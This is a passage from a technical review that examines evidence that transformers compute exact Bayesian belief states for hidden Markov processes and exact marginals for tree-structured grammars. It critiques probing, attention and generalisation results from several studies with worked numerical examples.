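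Their second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), is a harder test. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The next bit is random both after a complete triple and after the first bit of a triple, so the correct next-symbol prediction is the same in both cases. The belief states differ, however, because the bit after that is random in the first case and determined by the XOR in the second. An observer who starts without knowing where the triples begin can reach 36 different belief states.

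For RRXOR, the probe failed on every individual layer, including the final one. It succeeded only when Shai and colleagues concatenated the vectors from all layers. Distances between the recovered belief states then closely matched distances between the exact ones ($R^2 = 0.95$). They matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$).

They suggest that the last layer only has to produce the next-symbol prediction, so distinctions that don't affect it can disappear before the output while earlier layers still hold parts of them. That fits the data. But no component of the network receives all the layers joined together, so it was the probe that assembled the belief state from pieces. Later positions could collect the same pieces, because attention in each layer reads the earlier positions at that layer, or they could go back to the original symbols. The result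 shows that the information is present at a position, but not that the network ever combines it there.

A perfect predictor doesn't need linearly readable belief states. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without them. They also say they did not test whether their networks contain a circuit that performs Bayesian updates.

### What attention computes instead

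Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for that circuit in Mess3 networks with a single layer. Let $T^{(z)}$ be the matrix with entries $T_{ij}\,e_j(z)$, let $\pi$ be the distribution over states before any symbol, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. The exact belief state after *d* symbols is

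$$b_d = \frac{\pi\, T^{(z_1)}T^{(z_2)}\cdots T^{(z_d)}}{\pi\, T^{(z_1)}T^{(z_2)}\cdots T^{(z_d)}\,\mathbf{1}}.$$

This is the forward algorithm written as one product. The effect of each symbol depends on all the symbols before it, because its matrix multiplies their combined result.

Attention can't easily compute such a product. Its output at a position is a weighted sum with one vector for each position it attends to, and each of those vectors depends on what is stored at that position alone. In the first layer, that is just a symbol and its place in the sequence. The researchers therefore proposed a *constrained update* that fits this form:

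$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\pi\, T^{(z_s)}\,T^{\,d-s}}{\pi\, T^{(z_s)}\,\mathbf{1}} - \pi\right).$$

The fraction is the posterior over the present state given only the symbol at position *s*. Subtracting $\pi$ gives the change that this symbol alone would justify. The constrained update adds up these changes, treating each symbol as if it were the only evidence.

After a and then b, the latest symbol contributes (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133). By itself, the earlier a would now put the state at (0.480, 0.260, 0.260), so it contributes (0.147, −0.073, −0.073). Adding both to one third each gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), whereas the exact answer is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The next table compares the two for state 1:

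| Symbols | Exact probability of state 1 | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| a, b | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| a, a | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| a, a, a | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| a repeated indefinitely | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The constrained update exaggerates the effect of repeated evidence because each additional *a* adds its full contribution to the probability of state 1, no matter how high that probability already is. With the rules that Shai and colleagues used, two *a*'s in a row would give state 1 a "probability" of 1.29.

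Piotrowski and colleagues give two different versions of the constrained update but treat them as equal. The version in their main text rescales each row of the matrix separately. After the single symbol a, it gives state 1 a probability of 0.522 instead of 0.600. The equation above is the version from their appendix, which agrees with exact inference after one symbol.

#### Predictions about the weights

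The theory makes predictions about attention weights and value vectors as well as probe results. In Mess3, the change that a symbol justifies is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* (0.55 in the example) with each further step. Attention to a position should therefore fall by the same factor per step, regardless of which symbols appear. All value vectors for the same symbol should point in the same direction.

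The trained networks showed both patterns. The value vectors formed three clusters, one per symbol, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. Attention weights must sum to one, but the factors 1, 0.55, 0.3025 and so on sum to more than one. The network can compensate because value vectors can have any length and the residual stream already contains the current symbol's vector.

If *x* is above one third, the factor 1 − 3*x* is negative. With *x* = 0.5, the state changes at every step, so seeing *a* makes state 1 more likely now, less likely after one step and slightly more likely after two. One attention head can't produce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. The theory predicts that a network needs two heads with opposite value vectors, one for even distances and one for odd. Networks with one head predicted worse and showed an incomplete geometry, and adding a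 second head fixed both problems. These results support the proposed mechanism more strongly than a good probe fit would, because the theory predicted both the failure and the fix.

At the first two positions, the symbols' own vectors pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and the researchers say they don't know why. The constrained update closely matched the vectors after attention for α between 0.2 and 0.6, but the match gradually worsened outside that range.

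#### How does the network correct the estimate?

These networks had only one layer, so the feed-forward network in that layer corrected the estimate. After attention, the vectors formed the fractal that the constrained update predicts, and after the feed-forward network they formed the fractal of exact belief states.

Piotrowski and colleagues describe this correction as a smooth stretching and compressing of the first fractal into the second, but don't work out how it operates. It can't always be a smooth function of the constrained estimate alone. Take *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6 again, with symbols listed from oldest to newest:

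| Symbols | Constrained estimate | Exact belief state |
|---|---|---|
| b, b, b, a | (0.464, 0.472, 0.064) | (0.441, 0.412, 0.147) |
| a, a, a, b | (0.472, 0.464, 0.064) | (0.412, 0.441, 0.147) |

The two constrained estimates almost coincide, and each gives more probability to the wrong one of states 1 and 2. To correct both, the feed-forward network would need a very abrupt function or additional information, such as which symbol came last. The vector could well contain this information. After attention, the top two directions of variation accounted for 89% of the variance at these settings, and a third accounted for another 10%, although a triangle needs only two directions.

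For a and then b, the network's estimate after attention is (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), which matches no step of the textbook forward algorithm or of belief propagation with all messages sent at once. The forward algorithm passes through (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) and (0.480, 0.260, 0.260) on its way to the answer. Belief propagation would first estimate the present state from b alone, giving (0.200, 0.600, 0.200), and then give the exact answer. A probe trained on exact posteriors might still fit the network's intermediate vectors fairly well, and an experimenter could mistake the remaining error for noise.

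But the constrained update can't explain every process. In RRXOR, no single earlier symbol gives any information about the present state, so every term in the sum except the latest is zero. The exact belief state still depends on earlier symbols through their combinations. A network that predicts RRXOR well must therefore combine symbols in some other way, which the theory doesn't explain. Piotrowski and colleagues restrict their claims to Mess3 and note that deeper networks probably behave in more complicated ways.

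### Bayesian wind tunnels

The rules of Mess3 never change, so training can build a decay factor of 0.55 into the attention weights. Agarwal and colleagues made this impossible by drawing new rules for every training sequence. They call their tasks *Bayesian wind tunnels*, meaning artificial settings in which the exact posterior is known and there are too many possible cases to memorise.

In the bijection task, the network receives examples of a hidden one-to-one pairing of symbols and has to predict the partner of the next symbol. If that symbol has appeared before, its partner is certain. If it is new, each unused partner is equally likely. With 20 symbols and five pairs already shown, for example, each of the 15 unused partners has probability 1/15, and the entropy is log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of the exact entropy on average,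 over 2,000 pairings that weren't in its training data.

Agarwal and colleagues say this error is below the numerical noise of single-precision arithmetic, but that noise is only about one part in ten million. The match is still very good, though the posterior in this task is simple.

#### Sequences longer than those in training

The second task uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on sequences of 20 steps and tested it on longer ones. They also trained a version without attention in the top two layers, and a feed-forward network of the same size with no attention at all. The table gives the average error in entropy, in bits:

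| Network | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.00157 | 0.555 | 1.79 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.409 | not given | 0.402 |

They report that the transformer's error grows smoothly, with no jump after step 20, and take this as strong evidence that the network learned a recursive algorithm that works at any position. Their own averages suggest otherwise. Each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, so the first 20 predictions should be the same in a longer sequence. If the figures are averages over all steps, the average error for steps 21 to 30 must be

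$$\frac{30\times 0.0125 - 20\times 0.000075}{10} = 0.037 \text{ bits},$$

or about 500 times the average for the first 20 steps. For steps 31 to 50 it is 0.053 bits. The error therefore rises steeply just past the training length and much more slowly afterwards.

The forward algorithm's error wouldn't grow like this. If the hidden state can move from any value to any other, the effect of a small mistake gradually fades, just as the effect of old symbols does. Errors of 0.04 or 0.05 bits are still small, so the network had learned something that partly carries over to longer sequences, but the growth of the error is evidence against exact recursion.

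The version without late attention was nearly right at its training length but badly wrong at 50 steps, where its average error was 1.79 bits. For comparison, the entropy of a distribution over five states is at most 2.32 bits. So two networks can both closely match the exact entropies at the lengths they trained on and still compute quite different functions.

#### Problems with the reported results

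The paper describes the training target for the hidden Markov task in two ways, and the difference matters because a network trained on examples labelled with the hidden state is trained directly on the variable it is supposed to infer. Shai and colleagues trained their networks only on visible symbols.

The paper also gives two errors for this task. The transformer in the table above had an error of 0.000075 bits, while one in a comparison of architectures had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as much. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the comparison used a smaller model, but they give its size as 2.7 million parameters and the other model's as 2.68 million.

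The comparison also included LSTM and Mamba, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and update a fixed-size memory. A third task, associative recall, tested whether a network shown a list of pairs could return one item of a pair when given the other.

| Architecture | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
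| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | not given |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Mamba is better than a transformer at carrying a belief through random changes of state, while transformers are better at retrieval. Using the transformer that scored 0.000075 would reverse the first half of that conclusion. The LSTM's failure probably reflects this training procedure more than what LSTMs can do, since Shai and colleagues cite work that found belief states in recurrent networks trained on their processes. Agarwal and colleagues say in one place that the feed-forward network received the whole context at once and in another that it processed each position separately. If it processed each position separately, it couldn't have succeeded.

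According to the paper, the first layer sets up a list of hypotheses, the middle layers eliminate those that don't fit, and the last layers refine the probabilities. In the bijection network, removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. This shows the network needs all its layers, but removing a layer could do the same damage under almost any algorithm, because later layers learn to work with the output of earlier ones.

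Agarwal and colleagues also trained probes to predict the entropy of the exact posterior, and report that feed-forward networks improved these predictions more than attention did. However, the figure's caption is inconsistent about whether negative or positive values mean an improvement. In another test, renaming the hidden states left the error unchanged. Since training drew new rules for every sequence, renaming the states may just produce another random example like those in training.

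The paper gives good evidence that a small transformer's entropies can come very close to the exact ones at the sequence lengths used in training, but only weak evidence that the network runs the forward algorithm.

### Can a transformer work out which kind of rule applies?

Each task in the wind tunnels above involves only one kind of rule. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested whether a transformer can also infer which of two kinds of rule produced a sequence. In one version, a function on the numbers 0 to 15 is equally likely to be a rotation or an arbitrary one-to-one pairing. A rotation adds the same number to every input and wraps around after 15.

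The first example is equally likely under both kinds of rule. If the second example fits the same rotation, its output was certain under a rotation but had only a 1 in 15 chance under an arbitrary pairing. The probability of a rotation therefore rises from 0.5 to 15/16 = 0.938, and a third matching example raises it to 0.995. The exact prediction for the next input averages over both kinds of rule, so after two examples the output that fits the rotation should get a probability of 0.938 + 0.062/14 = 0.942.

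They trained transformers with 2.8 million parameters on several such pairs of rule types. In one condition each symbol kept its meaning throughout training, and in the other the researchers relabelled the symbols for every sequence. The table gives the average errors in entropy, in bits:

| Rule to detect | Fixed symbols | Relabelled symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Involution: applying *f* twice returns the input | 0.011 | 0.009 |
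| Involution or cycle of three | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Rotation: *x* + *c* | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication: *cx* | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Linear function: *ax* + *b* | 1.11 | not given |

A network can detect an involution by finding an earlier example in which the current input was the output. After *f*(3) = 9, for example, an involution must give *f*(9) = 3. This works whatever the symbols are named, but the names matter for rotations and multiplication because the network has to do arithmetic with the symbols. In the relabelled rotation task, a list at the start of each sequence gave the new order of the symbols, but a network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits.

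Dalal and colleagues checked where this failure came from. A separate network learned to translate relabelled symbols back into numbers with 100% accuracy. Another network that had to both translate the symbols and do the addition reached only 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. So the difficulty was in combining the two operations.

Relabelling the symbols once, before training, gave an error of 0.009 bits on rotations. The researchers rightly conclude that the symbols need stable meanings but don't have to be numbers. Ordinary numbers gave an error of 0.12 bits, though, and the two results should have been the same. Random starting weights contain no information about 4 coming after 3, so the symbols in both conditions are arbitrary but fixed. The difference presumably comes from how the runs were trained or from their random starting points, and it gives a sense of how much the other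 figures in the table could vary.

The failure on linear functions may also depend on training. A network with 25 million parameters did no better, at 1.12 bits. However, the rotation networks made no progress on rotations for 80,000 steps, then suddenly improved, and they learned about five times faster when training started with mostly rotations. Dalal and colleagues didn't try a similar start or longer training on linear functions, and they leave open whether the task is unlearnable.

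The researchers also examined a network that had failed on relabelled rotations and found that, on average, it put no more attention weight on the list of symbols than uniform attention would. For the networks that succeeded, they tested only outputs. They worked backwards from each network's prediction to the probability of a rotation it implied, for instance getting 0.938 from a prediction of 0.942. As with the lookup table for the chain A → B → C, this calculation doesn't show that the network represents the probability anywhere.

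#### Commercial models on the same task

Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution task to five commercial language models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The commercial models' errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with about 0.01 for the small trained transformer. Their estimates moved in the right direction as they saw more examples, but the exact posterior was not a fair standard for them.

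The models were told only that the function was one-to-one, not that half the functions were involutions, which the calculation of the exact posterior assumes. Among all one-to-one functions on 16 numbers, only about one in ten million is an involution without fixed points. Starting from that figure, it would be correct to require several confirmations before predicting one. The measurements were also rough, because the researchers had only the five most probable tokens from some models and 20 samples per question from others.

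In one comparison, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o's answers worse. Its next-token probabilities favoured the right answer 21.4% of the time, but after a chain of thought it was right only 9.0% of the time. In its reasoning, GPT-4o correctly stated that the function was one-to-one, then guessed among the unused outputs. Prystawski and colleagues found the opposite effect on Bayesian networks, but the GPT-4o comparison used only one prompt template.

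### Belief states in pretrained language models

Mess3 has three hidden states, but any realistic model of language would have an enormous number. Shai and colleagues point out that an exact belief state would then need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could represent at most a compressed version. Most tests on pretrained models therefore place sequences from small processes in the model's context.

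Balcells and colleagues linearly decoded the belief states of 40 hidden Markov models from the activations of Qwen3.5-9B, even though the model's outputs matched those of a predictor with a short memory. They suggest that the activations contain information useful for prediction that the outputs only partly reflect.

These two findings conflict less than they seem to. In the Mess3 example, after 11 steps, a symbol's contribution to the constrained update has fallen to 0.55¹¹, or about 0.1%, of its original size. The exact belief state therefore depends almost entirely on recent symbols, and a probe could recover most of it from activations that store only those symbols.

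Balcells and colleagues tested whether the model tracks more than the last few symbols by comparing activations on the original sequences with activations on sequences that preserve only short-range correlations. If the model tracks only the last few symbols, a probe should recover the belief state equally well from both. They conclude that the activations contain information about the belief state beyond the correlations between neighbouring symbols. This rules out a predictor that uses only those correlations, but not one with a somewhat longer memory. They also say it has not yet been established whether the model encodes the extra information in the belief-state representation itself.

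A hidden variable can also be continuous. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama-3.2 samples from a normal distribution and lets it generate more. To do this well, the model has to infer the mean and standard deviation from the samples alone. The paper studies how the model's activations encode beliefs about these two parameters, how those beliefs change with new evidence, and the effect of intervening on them.

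*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) brings the test closer to ordinary language by using natural-looking documents whose content depends partly on a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. The experimenters know the rules by which the state moves, so they can calculate an optimal observer's posterior at every token. They fitted a linear map from a trained network's activations to this posterior on 4,000 documents and tested it on 1,000 others.

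The map recovered the posterior, and two control networks help to interpret this result. On the first control, the map recovered the posterior poorly but still identified the current state better than chance, because ordinary text also contains the features that the experimenters used to mark the eight states. The second control had seen the eight states just as often, and the map could estimate the active state fairly well once that state had lasted for enough tokens. By then the optimal posterior puts almost all its probability on one state, and estimating it accurately no longer requires knowing how the states connect. Tokens just after a change of state are more informative, because the posterior there still depends on which states are neighbours in the ring.

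*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* describes the network's belief state as a noisier version of the optimal observer's. That description fits if the errors are random. In the one-layer Mess3 networks, the estimates after attention also resembled the exact posterior with errors added, but those errors were too large in a predictable direction whenever a symbol repeated. Sorting the first network's errors by the recent text would show whether they are also predictable.

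## Do transformers trained on tree-structured data compute the exact marginals?

Transformers trained on sequences from a fixed tree output probabilities very close to the exact marginals, even on some kinds of input absent from training. Their layers also recover the tree's hidden symbols from the bottom up, in the same order as belief propagation. But the experiments probed for the hidden symbols, not for the messages that belief propagation passes. On the data used, a network could get the symbols by looking them up, without handling any uncertainty.

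### A tree with a filter

Garnier-Brun and colleagues, whose hand-built construction came up earlier, ran the fullest set of experiments. As before, each sequence consists of the 16 leaves of a four-generation binary tree. There are four possible symbols, so there are 16 possible pairs of children. Each parent symbol can produce four of these pairs, with random and unequal probabilities, and no two parents share a pair. Anyone who knows the rules and sees the whole sequence can therefore work back to the root by repeatedly replacing each pair with its only possible parent.

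A *filter*, with a setting *k* from 0 to 4, removes correlations from the top of the tree. At *k* = 0, the tree is intact. At *k* = 2, the process draws the four symbols two levels below the root independently given the root, then branches normally. Each of those symbols keeps the same probabilities given the root, but strong correlations exist only within blocks of four leaves. At *k* = 4, the process draws every leaf independently given the root. Belief propagation can compute exact marginals for any setting, and BP$_k$ is the version that assumes setting *k*.

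A smaller tree shows what the filter does. It has two symbols, two generations and four leaves, and the root is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

| Parent | Children | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 0 | 0.2 |

Suppose the sequence is `? 1 0 0`. If the missing symbol is 0, the left pair comes from a 1, the right pair comes from a 0, and the root must be 1. The three rules used have probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, so their product is 0.144. If the missing symbol is 1, the root must be 0 and the product is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The missing symbol is therefore 0 with probability 0.144/0.225 = 0.64.

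At *k* = 1, the root draws its two children separately, so either root could have produced the sequence and the calculation has to add up both cases. Leaving out factors that cancel, the weight for 0 is 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.104 and the weight for 1 is 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.097. The results for all three settings are:

| Assumed process | Probability that the missing symbol is 0 |
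|---|---|
| Intact tree (*k* = 0) | 0.640 |
| Root's children drawn separately (*k* = 1) | 0.517 |
| All four leaves drawn separately (*k* = 2) | 0.887 |

All three versions would guess 0, so on this sequence one can only tell them apart by their probabilities.

### Do the probabilities match?

Garnier-Brun and colleagues used small transformers with four layers, one attention head per layer and attention over the whole sequence. In *root classification*, the network received all 16 leaves and predicted the root. In *masked-symbol prediction*, it predicted one leaf hidden at a random position. The training labels in both tasks were the actual symbols, not probabilities.

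With enough training data, the networks reached the best possible accuracy on both tasks, and the KL divergence between their outputs and the exact marginals became small. This is expected for root classification on the intact tree. The leaves determine the root, so the exact posterior gives one symbol a probability of 1, matching the training label. The filtered trees and the masked-symbol task are more informative because the exact marginals usually spread probability over several symbols.

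The paper treats this match as strong evidence that the networks carry out exact inference, since the labels don't contain the correct probabilities. However, the cross-entropy argument from earlier already implies that the best predictor trained on such labels outputs the posterior. Outputting the posterior for unfamiliar inputs is harder. Under the intact grammar, every pair of symbols has a parent, so all $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, sequences are possible. Hiding one symbol gives 16 × $4^{15}$, or about 17 billion, different inputs. A training set of 262,144 sequences covers at most 4.2 million of them, or 0.02%. Although likely inputs turn up more often than this suggests, the network can't have learned the probabilities for each input separately.

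### Testing the network against the wrong algorithm

The researchers then tested networks on data with a different filter setting from the training data. The correct reference is belief propagation with the *training* assumptions, even though they are wrong for the new data. For example, a network that has learned to do inference for *k* = 1 should output 0.517 when it receives `? 1 0 0` from the intact tree, although the correct probability is 0.64.

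The networks had the same accuracy as this mismatched version of belief propagation, whether they were trained on filtered data and tested on intact data or the reverse.

This is better evidence than high accuracy on ordinary test data, where all good methods score close to the same maximum and are hard to tell apart. On mismatched data, belief propagation gets particular answers wrong because its assumptions don't hold. Training never rewarded the network for those errors, and a network relying on rough rules of thumb would probably make different ones. If the network's accuracy falls exactly as far as that of BP$_k$, it has probably learned the assumptions of the training process and is still applying them.

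Two predictors with the same accuracy can make different errors, so the researchers also compared the network's probabilities directly with the exact marginals on sequences drawn uniformly at random. The two still correlated strongly, but with more scatter than on ordinary data. The intact grammar can generate all of these sequences, though most are very unlikely, and belief propagation is exact on all of them. The scatter therefore shows that the network approximates the exact marginals, and does so best on the kind of sequence it saw most in training.

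A perfect match in this test can show which posterior the network computes, but not the steps it uses. Listing every possible tree for `? 1 0 0` under the assumption *k* = 1 would also give 0.517.

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports a trained network whose posteriors on new graphs had an average error of 0.00075. It concludes that training had found the weights for belief propagation, but the low error doesn't establish this, because other weights could produce the same outputs.

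### The order in which the correlations appear

During training, the predictions were first closest to those of BP$_4$, the version of belief propagation that ignores all grouping among the leaves. They then became closest to versions with smaller and smaller *k*, until they matched BP$_0$. In the small tree, a network that learned in this order would give the missing 0 a probability of 0.887, then 0.517, and finally 0.640. The probability would not fall and then rise if the network's predictions only became more confident.

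In masked-symbol prediction, accuracy rose in clear steps as the network learned correlations over longer distances. In root classification, accuracy on heavily filtered data first rose during training and then fell to the level of BP$_0$ on the same data, because the network had begun to rely on long-range correlations that the filtered data don't contain. Training took about 1,000 passes through the data for masked-symbol prediction and about ten for root classification, probably because the root labels give the network direct information about the top of the tree.

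These are stages of training, so we can't infer from them what happens from layer to layer in the finished network. BP$_4$ uses all the visible leaves but assumes the wrong structure, whereas the first round of belief propagation on the correct, intact tree uses only the nearest evidence. A network could learn the correlations in this order and compute its final answer in a quite different order.

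### What happens inside the layers?

Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged the attention weights over 10,000 sequences for networks trained on masked symbols at each filter setting. At *k* = 4 the weights were nearly uniform. At *k* = 3 the positions attended mostly to their immediate neighbours, and as the filter weakened, the blocks of positions that attended to each other grew to match the blocks of correlated leaves. On the intact tree, early layers combined close neighbours and later layers combined larger blocks, as would be expected if each layer handled one level of the tree. The pattern was harder to see in the networks trained on root classification, where the final readout uses every position.

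The researchers also probed the network trained on masked symbols. For each layer and tree level, they trained a small neural network with 64 hidden units to predict a leaf's ancestor at that level from the vector at the leaf's position. Accuracy was high for the parent from the first layer, for ancestors up to the grandparent from the second, and so on. It was lower for ancestors further up.

The probes might have done the parsing themselves. The paper argues against this because the probes' results differ between layers, even though the researchers trained all the probes in the same way. The difference shows when the necessary information reaches a position, but that information could arrive as separate leaves, and the probe might then do the rest of the parsing. To find the great-grandparent this way, the probe would have to perform three levels of lookup on eight leaves. That would be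 hard for a probe with 64 hidden units trained on 16,384 sequences, so the transformer had probably done much of the parsing already.

Two further checks support this. Probes trained only on the first and last positions still recovered the ancestors in the same order when tested on all positions, though less accurately. In networks trained on filtered data, probes on the last layer recovered only the ancestors below the filter, which for *k* = 2 meant those up to two levels above the leaves. The network therefore learns to encode higher ancestors because doing so helps on its training data, not because any four-layer transformer would do so automatically.

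A network trained to predict masked symbols also needed far fewer labelled sequences to learn root classification afterwards, even when the researchers froze its layers and trained only a new readout. Its earlier training included no root labels, so it must have learned from the leaves alone much of what it needed to infer the root.

### Is this belief propagation?

These results are consistent with a network that works up the tree one level per layer. It is harder to tell whether the network passes probabilities up the tree, because most of the hidden symbols are certain when the tree is intact.

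When a sequence has one hidden leaf, every branch that doesn't contain it is fully visible, so the rules determine the symbol at the top of that branch. Only the hidden leaf and its ancestors are uncertain, and choosing a candidate for the leaf determines the ancestors too. To get the exact marginals, we only need to try each of the four candidates, look up its ancestors up to the root, multiply the root's probability by the probabilities of the four rules along the way, and rescale the products to sum to 1. The 0.64 in the small example comes from this calculation.

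Belief propagation gives the same numbers, and on this task each message from a visible branch puts all its weight on one symbol. A probe that correctly predicts the ancestor therefore doesn't show whether the network computed such a message or looked up the symbol. The task requires almost no summing over hidden variables, which is the main reason to use belief propagation.

On the filtered trees, the root stays uncertain even when every leaf is visible. The outputs matched the exact marginals there as well, so the networks can evidently take account of some uncertainty about hidden symbols. But the layer-by-layer probes used only the network trained on the intact tree, and the experiments left out two tests. One would hide several leaves at once, so that some ancestors have probabilities such as 0.7 and 0.3, and check whether the vectors contain those values at the right layer. The other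 would change the representation of an ancestor and check whether the prediction changes by the right amount.

The network does not need one layer per tree level to get the right answers. On root classification, three layers did about as well as four, and only the single-layer network needed much more data.

All the main results come from one randomly generated grammar, but root classification gave qualitatively similar results on others. Networks that read from left to right, rather than seeing the whole sequence at once, can also closely match exact inference. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), a five-layer network of this kind was trained on 32-symbol sequences from a fixed tree with similar rules. At every position, its loss was within 0.007 nats of the optimum calculated by belief propagation.

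### Inference when the tree is unknown

In language, the tree differs from sentence to sentence, and a single sentence can have more than one. "I saw him with the binoculars" has two parse trees, one for each person who might have had the binoculars.

The exact method here is again the inside-outside algorithm. Let $\alpha(A,i,j)$ be the inside probability of category *A* for the words from *i* to *j*. For single words it comes straight from the grammar, and for longer stretches

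$$\alpha(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\sum_{k=i}^{j-1}P(A\to BC)\,\alpha(B,i,k)\,\alpha(C,k+1,j).$$

The sum over *k* covers every place where the stretch could split in two. The outside probability $\beta(A,i,j)$ is the probability of everything else in the sentence together with a gap of category *A* from *i* to *j*. It starts at 1 for the root and the whole sentence, and the algorithm then works downwards:

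$$\beta(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\Big[\sum_{k<i}P(B\to CA)\,\alpha(C,k,i{-}1)\,\beta(B,k,j)+\sum_{k>j}P(B\to AC)\,\alpha(C,j{+}1,k)\,\beta(B,i,k)\Big].$$

The two terms cover the cases where *A* is the right or left child of *B*. The posterior probability that *A* spans words *i* to *j* is $\alpha\beta$ divided by the probability of the sentence.

Suppose a three-word sentence has two possible parses. With probability 0.3, the root splits into a phrase X and the third word, and X produces the first two words with probability 0.2. With probability 0.7, the root splits into the first word and a phrase Y, which produces the last two words with probability 0.4. X has an inside probability of 0.2 and an outside probability of 0.3, and their product is 0.06. Y has an inside probability of 0.4 and an outside probability of 0.7, and their product is 0.28. The probability of the sentence is the sum of the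 two products, 0.34. Dividing each product by this sum gives a posterior of 0.18 for X and 0.82 for Y.

#### Probing for the probabilities of phrases

Zhao and colleagues came closest to looking for such numbers inside a network. They trained BERT-style models on artificial sentences generated from a grammar of English, so that the models couldn't use word meanings to guess the structure. They then trained probes on the last layer to predict the probability that a given stretch of words formed a phrase. The probes received the vectors of the stretch's first and last words, and the target was the probability of the stretch's most likely category, rescaled within each sentence.

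The table gives the correlation between the predictions of small neural probes and the exact values, for newspaper sentences:

| Words in the stretch | One-layer model | 12-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The one-layer column makes it hard to accept Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that training leads the models towards the inside-outside algorithm. A single layer can't build up probabilities from short stretches to long ones as their construction does, yet its correlations are only slightly lower. Much of the information the probes recover must therefore be available without the algorithm, for instance from words that often begin or end a phrase. The extra layers help, most clearly on longer stretches, but a correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40% of the variance unexplained.

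A control with random labels showed that probes for the shape of the parse tree can also score well by memorising. On the last layer of the 12-layer model, a linear probe scored 79.9% on the real task and 60.8% when each word was given a random label. A more powerful neural probe scored lower on the real task, at 77.6%, but higher on the random labels, at 68.7%, because it was better at memorising them.

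#### Long and ambiguous sequences

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed much harder grammars, with only three symbols in most levels and sequences of up to 729 symbols. Many short stretches fit several rules, so parsing them often requires reading far ahead. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 small to predict the next symbol and compared the outputs with the true probabilities. They also trained linear probes on the last layer to identify each symbol's hidden ancestors.

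These are the results on their hardest grammar:

| Network | KL divergence from the true probabilities | Probe accuracy just below the root |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 design | 0.00455 | 85.9% |
| Attention based on relative position | 0.00043 | 93.5% |
| Fixed, uniform attention | 0.00112 | 93.5% |
| Untrained GPT-2 | not given | 68.6% |

Left-to-right transformers can also come very close to the exact probabilities when the tree varies. A model trained to fill in masked symbols did worse near the root, with a probe accuracy of 77.5%. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that this model can usually predict a masked symbol from the nearest 20 or so symbols and rarely needs the upper levels of the tree.

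In the ordinary networks, positions where a subtree ends attended more than expected to the nearest ends of other subtrees. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem by combining stored answers to smaller ones. The inside-outside algorithm is an example. This attention pattern would be a sensible way to combine two neighbouring phrases into a larger one. But the network with fixed attention can't attend selectively to the ends of subtrees, because its attention weights don't depend on the text. It still predicted better than the original GPT-2 design, and ancestors could be read from it as easily as from the best network. Ordinary networks may use the attention pattern to solve the task, but a network can produce accurate outputs and have readable ancestors without it.

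The probes also covered only the phrases in the true parse. Dynamic programming must track false candidates too, such as a pair of symbols that fits a rule but turns out to belong to a larger group. Allen-Zhu and Li note that its steps can run in exponentially many orders, and they claim only that the networks do something similar to dynamic programming.

#### Where ambiguity causes failures

The clearest negative result comes from *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, in which Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023) trained transformers to output the most probable parse of a sentence directly. The CKY algorithm finds this parse, and is the counterpart of the inside algorithm, which sums over all parses. On English newspaper text, their method scored 95.6 out of 100 on a measure of correct phrases. This was as good as a comparable parser that runs CKY, and their method was about twice as fast.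 On randomly generated grammars, where the most probable parse is known exactly, performance fell as the grammars became more ambiguous. They conclude that the networks were probably not running CKY.

This conflicts less with the close matches in probability than it may seem to. If two parses have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a network that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 is off by only 0.02 on each but picks the wrong parse. Ambiguous grammars produce more near-ties, so even a good approximation should make more of these mistakes on them, though an exact algorithm would make none.

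### Newer work on varying trees

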